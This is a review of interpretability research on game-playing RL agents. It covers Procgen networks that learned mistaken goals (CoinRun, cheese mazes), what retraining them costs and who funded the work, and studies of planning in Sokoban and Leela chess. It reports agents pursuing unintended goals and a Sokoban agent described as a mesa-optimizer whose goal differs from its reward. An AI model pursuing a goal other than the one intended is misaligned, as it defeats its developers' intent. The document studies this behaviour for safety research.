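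*Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024), an account of a beginner's project, gives a price of about £45 for renting a V100 from Amazon for 30 hours, or £1.50 an hour. The author had looked up this price for a planned run, so it is an estimate and not a bill. At that rate, training the networks again would cost:

| Networks | Steps | GPU hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
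| One maze network | 200 million | 30 | £45 |
| All 15 maze networks | 3 billion | 450 | £675 |
| Hilton's main CoinRun network | 2 billion | 300 | £450 |

The last row assumes the same speed as for the maze networks, though Hilton's smaller network might well train faster.

Running a trained network takes far less computing than training one. Mini and colleagues ran each of the 15 networks in 10,000 mazes. If each maze took 100 steps on average, that would be 1 million steps per network, or 0.5% of the steps needed to train it, with no weights to update.

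£675 is not much money for a funded group. The 450 hours matter more, since they amount to almost 19 days on a single graphics processor, even if every run works the first time. Someone without a graphics processor would wait much longer. The beginner's agent took about an hour to reach nearly 100,000 steps on an ordinary processor while also recording video. At that pace, 200 million steps would take about 83 days.

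Sharing a network also lets researchers check each other's claims about it. Trim and Grayston, for example, searched for cheese channels in networks from the same series that Turner's group studied. If two groups get different results from the same network, the difference must come from their methods or the layers they examined, but if one group trained a new network, it could also come from chance during training.

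### Who paid for the work

Hilton and his co-authors did the early work at OpenAI. After that, most of the documented funding came from charitable grants and programmes for new researchers:

| Funder | What it supported |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | The work of Langosco and colleagues |
| Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization | The same work |
| Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing long-term risks | Sharkey; later Austin Meek and part of Turner's work on the maze agent |
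| German Research Foundation | Sharkey |
| SERI MATS, a mentorship programme for AI safety research | Mini and Peli Grietzer |
| Lightspeed Grants | The maze project as a whole |

The Long-Term Future Fund also supported the maze project as a whole. Neither research paper gives the size of its grants.

Computing was probably a small part of the total cost. The experiments published by Langosco and colleagues required at least 22 training runs: five for CoinRun with different shares of displaced coins, 15 for the maze series, one for the choice between colour and shape, and one for Keys and Chests. At 30 hours each, that is 660 GPU hours, or about £990 at the rate above. The true cost must be higher, because the team also repeated experiments with different random seeds and presumably had some failed runs. Even several times that amount would not pay a researcher for long, and most of the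 grants named in the papers' acknowledgements went to individuals.

### Invitations to newcomers

Hilton's team ended its 2020 study with a list of open questions and suggested that simply applying existing methods carefully to more networks could be worthwhile. Neel Nanda, who specializes in interpreting language models, made a more specific invitation in *200 COP in MI*. This is part of a series, begun in December 2022, on 200 "concrete open problems" in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes internally.

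One of Nanda's problems is to explain what happens inside any of the agents with mistaken goals that Langosco's and Shah's teams had trained. Another, which he rates as harder, is to predict the CoinRun agent's mistake using methods like those of Hilton's team. Researchers would have to examine an agent trained on ordinary levels and forecast, before anyone has tested it with the coin moved, that it will run past the coin. Koch and Langosco already knew the CoinRun agent would do this when they looked inside it.

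Nanda linked to a spreadsheet where readers could sign up for a problem and find collaborators. He advised them to start from two nearly identical inputs that lead the network to different actions. Turner's cheese vector comes from such a pair. Nanda also commented on the original proposal for the maze project, though that doesn't mean his list prompted it.

He also warned that reinforcement learning might be a bad first project, because it adds complications and there is less prior work to build on. He suggested two of DeepMind's grid games, whose agents have tiny networks, as possible starting points. In one, the agent earns a point for each tree it chops down and has to learn to leave enough trees standing for new ones to grow.

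DeepMind had not released any code for the tree game, so *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* rebuilt it from the written description. The author, who had confirmed with the researchers that no code was available, did the work in May and June 2024 as a project for a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety. The author had never used C++ but turned Procgen's code for Miner into a working game called Treechop, then trained an agent on it with Langosco and colleagues' training code.

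Most of the difficulties came from the surrounding software. Old packages conflicted, the differences between OpenAI's code and the modified version were poorly documented, and the video recorder needed a manual patch. The author, a beginner, used the published code to build a new game in two months. They had also hoped to reproduce DeepMind's result and then examine the network, but put off both.

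Procgen has not become easier to install since then. Its latest release, version 0.10.7 from January 2022, supports only Python 3.7 to 3.10, although Ecosyste.ms recorded an upload to the repository in March 2026. Cobbe and colleagues have archived their original training code. EnvPool packages version 0.10.7 of the games with newer supporting software.

### The costs of reuse

Researchers who reuse code also inherit its flaws. Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from the code and settings of the original colour-and-shape experiment, so they could trace the vanishing lines and gems to their source and fix the problem. Combining material from different teams can also introduce mismatches, such as the one between CoinRun versions that Hilton pointed out to Koch and Langosco.

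Many conclusions about what happens inside these agents depend on a few networks, which is a more serious problem. Langosco and colleagues report that the mistaken goals appeared consistently across several random seeds, so the behaviour doesn't depend on a single training run. But Mini and colleagues identified the 11 cheese-tracking channels mainly by studying one network, and most of the Heist results come from a single checkpoint. Training starts from random weights, so we have no reason to expect channel 55 of another maze network to track the cheese. Other networks may well have several channels that track it at once, but we can't establish that by studying only one.

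Having 14 other maze networks helps less than one might expect, because each was trained with a cheese region of a different size. If the 3×3 network behaves differently from the 5×5 one, the cause could be the size of the region or chance. Researchers would have to train several networks for each size to tell which.

A short calculation shows how many networks it takes to notice an uncommon outcome. Suppose 10% of the agents from a given training procedure solve the task in an unusual way. The probability that a sample of *n* agents contains at least one of them is

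1 − 0.9ⁿ

For a single agent, that chance is 10%, and it takes 29 agents to reach 95%. Training 29 agents at 30 hours each would take 870 GPU hours and cost about £1,300. The outliers that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found were much rarer, at around one in 500, so a sample of 29 would miss an outlier of that kind about 94% of the time.

Hilton's CoinRun network, the maze networks and the Heist network are also similar. All are fairly small convolutional networks trained with PPO. DeepMind's quite different CoinRun agents made the same mistake, but their networks may represent coins differently. Small size may not make these networks easier to understand. Nanda recommends starting with the smallest network that can do the task, but notes that small image networks have generally been harder to interpret than larger ones, while he reports the opposite for language models.

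Faster games reduce the need to reuse old networks. In the 5×5 mazes of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where a run takes 40 minutes, a researcher could train 29 agents in about 19 hours. But the agents would be playing a simpler game, so the results would not directly test what Turner's group found in the larger mazes.

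## Later testbeds for interpreting game-playing agents

Procgen's games mainly test quick reactions, so they are poorly suited to finding agents that plan far ahead. Even in Maze, a wrong turn adds only a few steps. The standard agents also have no memory for storing a plan. Levels appear as small images that sometimes scroll, so labelling every object takes work, and the games run on CPUs rather than on the GPU that trains the network.

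Researchers later turned to other games to interpret agents. They have studied the puzzle game Sokoban most thoroughly, because its agent has a memory, its board consists of separate squares, and careless moves can't be undone.

### A puzzle with irreversible moves

In Sokoban, the player walks into boxes to push them onto target squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, which can make the level unsolvable. The agents in the following studies played Boxoban, DeepMind's collection of generated Sokoban levels. Each level has four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 area to move in, and 900,000 of the levels are for training.

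DeepMind researchers led by Arthur Guez introduced the agent, called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), in 2019. It is *model-free*, meaning it has no built-in component for predicting what the game will do next. Its main part is a stack of convolutional layers with memory, and each channel in a layer has one activation per square of the board. The usual version has three layers with 32 channels each and runs the stack three times before every move, with each run called a tick.

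Guez's team found that the agent solved more levels if it had to wait at the start while its network kept running. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of 4.7% for six waiting steps. This suggests that the agent plans, but the extra time might also help a set of complicated reflexes, for instance by letting information spread across the board. Researchers had to look inside the network to decide between these explanations.

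### Arrows on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. To look for plans, they trained linear probes to answer two questions about every square:

- From which direction will the player next step onto this square, if ever?
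- In which direction will the player next push a box off this square, if ever?

The five possible answers to each question are the four directions and "never". For each answer k, the probe computes the score w_k · g, where g lists the 32 activations at that square and w_k lists the learned weights. It then picks the answer with the highest score. A probe with only 160 weights can hardly solve the puzzle on its own, and probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse. Adding the activations at the eight neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores its information about a square at that square.

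The answers, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent first marked a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves better over successive ticks.

To test whether the arrows affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for a direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, compared with when they added random weights of similar size.

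| Edited layer | Player's route (%) | Random weights (%) | Box's route (%) | Random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Like the edit to the Heist agent, "never" might simply make an area look like solid wall to the agent. But in the published examples, the decoded arrows also changed to follow the long route, even though the researchers had added a direction only at its start. So the agent apparently formed a new plan, whether it treated the short route as unwanted or as blocked.

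The agent began to benefit from waiting at about the point in training when the probes began to find clear arrows in its last layer, which fits the other evidence that it plans. The evidence that it evaluates its plans was weaker, because it consisted of examples in which a better route replaced a bad one.

### Harder levels and pacing

Taufeeque's team at the research organization FAR.AI worked on the same question at the same time. The team trained its own DRC for 2 billion steps, eight times as many as Bush's agent was trained for. It also used Boxoban's hard levels, because most of Bush's handmade levels don't require long-term planning.

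Adding a probe's weights was too crude an edit for the hard levels. The team instead changed the activations h by the smallest amount that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Here p is the vector of the probe's weights. For example, if h is (−1, 2) and p is (3, 4), the score h·p is 5. To raise the score to 30, the formula multiplies p by (30 − 5)/25 = 1 and adds the result to h, which gives (2, 6), with a score of 30. If the score is already above α, the formula leaves h unchanged.

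The probe for box moves predicted over 90% of them 50 steps in advance. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the activations to favour a different direction, the agent's action changed accordingly in 49.3% of cases. The agent seemed to avoid pushes that would obviously make the level unsolvable, so the team also tried all three other directions and counted a success if any of them worked, which raised the figure to 82.5%. The same test for the player's moves gave only 20.7%, which suggests that the plan consists mainly of routes for the boxes.

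The team also explained why the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points with every step. Most of these cycles began in the first five steps of a level. At the start of a cycle, the decoded plan was worse than at comparable moments, and it then improved about 60% faster per step. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced cycles with an equal number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The agent had apparently learned during training to walk in circles to gain time to plan.

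The 2024 study distinguishes having a plan from *search*, which means generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and picking the best. The team found strong evidence that the agent has a plan but very little that it searches. The agent sometimes dropped one route for another, but the team saw no sign that it held several plans at once and compared them. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and waiting did not help the agent more in levels where a standard search program had to examine more positions. The team had low confidence in this negative conclusion about search.

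### How the network extends a route

A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found much of the mechanism in the weights. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they inspected all 96 channels of the same network and found that the plan can be read without a probe. For example, a high activation at a square in a *path channel* for pushing right means that a box there will go right. They labelled 59 channels as path channels, including some that combine several directions. Long-term path channels store a push that has to wait until another box has crossed the same square.

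The researchers tested these labels by erasing what channels had carried over from earlier steps. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels. Editing the box channels changed the agent's action as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more often than editing with the earlier probe.

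The network's filters, or kernels, build the plan roughly like this:

1. Filters that respond to boxes, targets and the player activate path channels on nearby squares, which gives each route a start.
2. Other filters extend the routes. If the "right" channel is active at one square, a forward filter activates it one square further right. A backward filter extends a route to the left from a target, so the two ends can meet. Filters for turning are weaker, so routes tend to go straight until something stops them.
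3. Obstacles put negative numbers into the path channels. The extension filters carry these back along the route and erase its last squares, which lets another route take over.
4. If two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested parts of this account by changing the weights. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active. Making the extension filters 1.4 times as strong let the agent solve a 40×40 level, though it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The main mechanisms also appeared in four other networks trained from different random seeds, a check that most studies of Procgen networks don't include.

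The third step supplies much of what Bush's case for planning lacked. The network predicts that a push into a wall is impossible and corrects the route. The fourth step adds something close to search, since the network briefly represents competing routes before settling on one. This doesn't quite contradict the 2024 result, because the routes compete square by square and a probe for one value per complete plan could have missed that.

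The 2025 paper goes further and calls the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a term that Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that pursues its own goal through internal reasoning. The agent's goal differs slightly from the reward. It loses points for each step, but the path channels don't encode how long a route is. The agent usually takes shorter routes because they connect first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one. Calling these activations a value function is still an interpretation, as the competition between routes has built-in biases towards some directions. 21 of the 96 channels also remain unexplained. "Planning" fits the evidence well, but whether the agent is a mesa-optimizer depends on how much a system must represent before what it pursues counts as a goal.

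The Sokoban results have since become a test for AI systems that do research. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked whether it plans, without showing them the answer. Chung also worked on Bush's study. The group recovered an average of 8.33 of that study's 11 main findings, or 75.8%, but never discovered that the agent plans from both ends. The group had no internet access, though the 2025 paper may have been in its language models' training data. Other research systems using some of the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2%, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result.

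### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is one of the strongest chess engines and was not built for interpretability research. It normally combines a network with a program that searches through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched the search off and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights, about 85 times as many as the DRC, and keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

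The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning first move. They kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for example by adding a piece. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. If a square matters to Leela's choice, copying its activations should make the correct first move less probable.

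The network's choice of first move depended strongly on the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Copying that square's activations in one layer reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square produced an average reduction of only 0.55. A probe also predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

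Jenner's team studied difficult puzzles and a single line of play, so their work didn't show that Leela compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs that Leela considers several lines and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this behavior varies greatly between positions.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each of Leela's layers into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final output did not. Jenner's tests still found look-ahead in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The last layers had shifted towards safer moves, often away from a winning sacrifice. Editing the activations to give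 less weight to the opponent's threats led Leela to solve 71.7% of these puzzles.

Leela's value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen one in 97.0% of cases. CoinRun agents showed a similar split when their critics assigned high value to the end wall but their actors ran through it. Leela's training procedure would also have favoured the correct move. When Sandmann and colleagues ran its search on the puzzles, the resulting target put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the solution. The preference for safety therefore probably came from ordinary games, where it is sensible, and carried over to positions where it isn't. Finding a plan inside an agent is thus not enough to show that the agent follows it.

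### Grid worlds and survival games

MiniGrid, the family of small grid games in which Wei proposed the key vector, is simpler than Sokoban or chess. In 2023, Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese studied a *decision transformer* in MiniGrid, a network that learns from recorded games to predict the next action from the moves so far and the reward still to come. A user can request a high or low score, and a researcher can trace how the request changes the action. Taufeeque's 2024 paper groups this work with studies that mostly identify how networks represent states or single concepts rather than whole plans.

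Another approach is to train a policy that people can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) replaces the neural network with a decision tree, a series of simple tests that ends in an action. In the MiniGrid game DistShift, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. Readers of the tree could see that the agent had learned a policy for this one layout, without having to design test levels first. Training on levels with random positions fixed the problem.

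The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization, but an agent trained on a single layout may have learned only a sequence of moves. Reading the tree makes it possible to check whether it did.

Games written in JAX run faster. They include the regret study's mazes, such as Cheese in the Corner, and the survival game Craftax. Craftax has nine floors, and as *GlyphBench* (2026) explains, players see only their surroundings and have to remember useful places and return to them. This makes Craftax a natural place to look for memory and long-range plans, but the researchers who tried to redirect a Craftax agent's goals found no long-range plans.

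*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) studies the critic of a PPO agent trained on Crafter, the simpler game on which Craftax builds. The agent trained for 10 billion steps, 50 times the length of a standard Procgen run. The method changes one part of what the agent observes and checks whether the critic's value estimate changes as the game's rules imply. The critic had learned, for example, that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe and that water is worth more to a thirsty player. These results describe what the critic predicts, and the actor may still pursue something different.

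### Where Procgen still has the advantage

The table compares Procgen with the two testbeds that have produced the most detailed results on planning.

| | Procgen | Sokoban | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual input | 64×64 colour image with varied scenery | 10×10 image, one pixel per square, or a labelled grid | Grids marking the position of each kind of piece |
| Variety | 16 games with generated levels | One game, 900,000 training levels | One game, 900,000 puzzles to choose from |
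| Known best play | Shortest route in Maze; often only an estimated top score elsewhere | Shortest solutions from a search program, published for reuse | Best line known for each puzzle |
| Released networks | CoinRun, all 16 games and the maze series | DRC and a network without memory | The engine's own networks |
| Cost | About 30 GPU hours to train one agent | 2 billion training steps for the FAR.AI agent | No training; about one GPU day for Jenner's experiments |

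The Sokoban researchers could compare an agent's plan with what it should have done because the puzzles had known solutions and labelled squares. The same features make Sokoban a poor testbed for studying vision. A box is one brown pixel, so the network never has to learn what a box looks like, and it can't make the kind of mistake Hilton's CoinRun agent made when it confused a coin with a curved shape in the background. Studying how agents handle colour and shape requires larger images, so Brown and Young built their own mazes.

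Procgen's 16 games also use the same screen size and buttons, so a researcher can try a method on a platform game and then, with few changes, on a maze. The Sokoban and chess results come mostly from one game each, although Bush's team also reports signs of planning in a small version of *Pac-Man*.

Procgen's biggest advantage is its well-documented agents with the wrong goal. The Sokoban agents learned to push boxes onto targets, as intended, and none of the three studies arranged the training levels so that another goal would earn the same reward. Researchers could do this by always placing the targets in one corner during training, as Koch and colleagues did with the cheese, and then moving them for testing. The path channels would show whether the backward half of the plan still starts at the targets or at the empty corner. If it starts at the corner, researchers could watch the agent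 form a plan for the wrong goal before it pushes a box.
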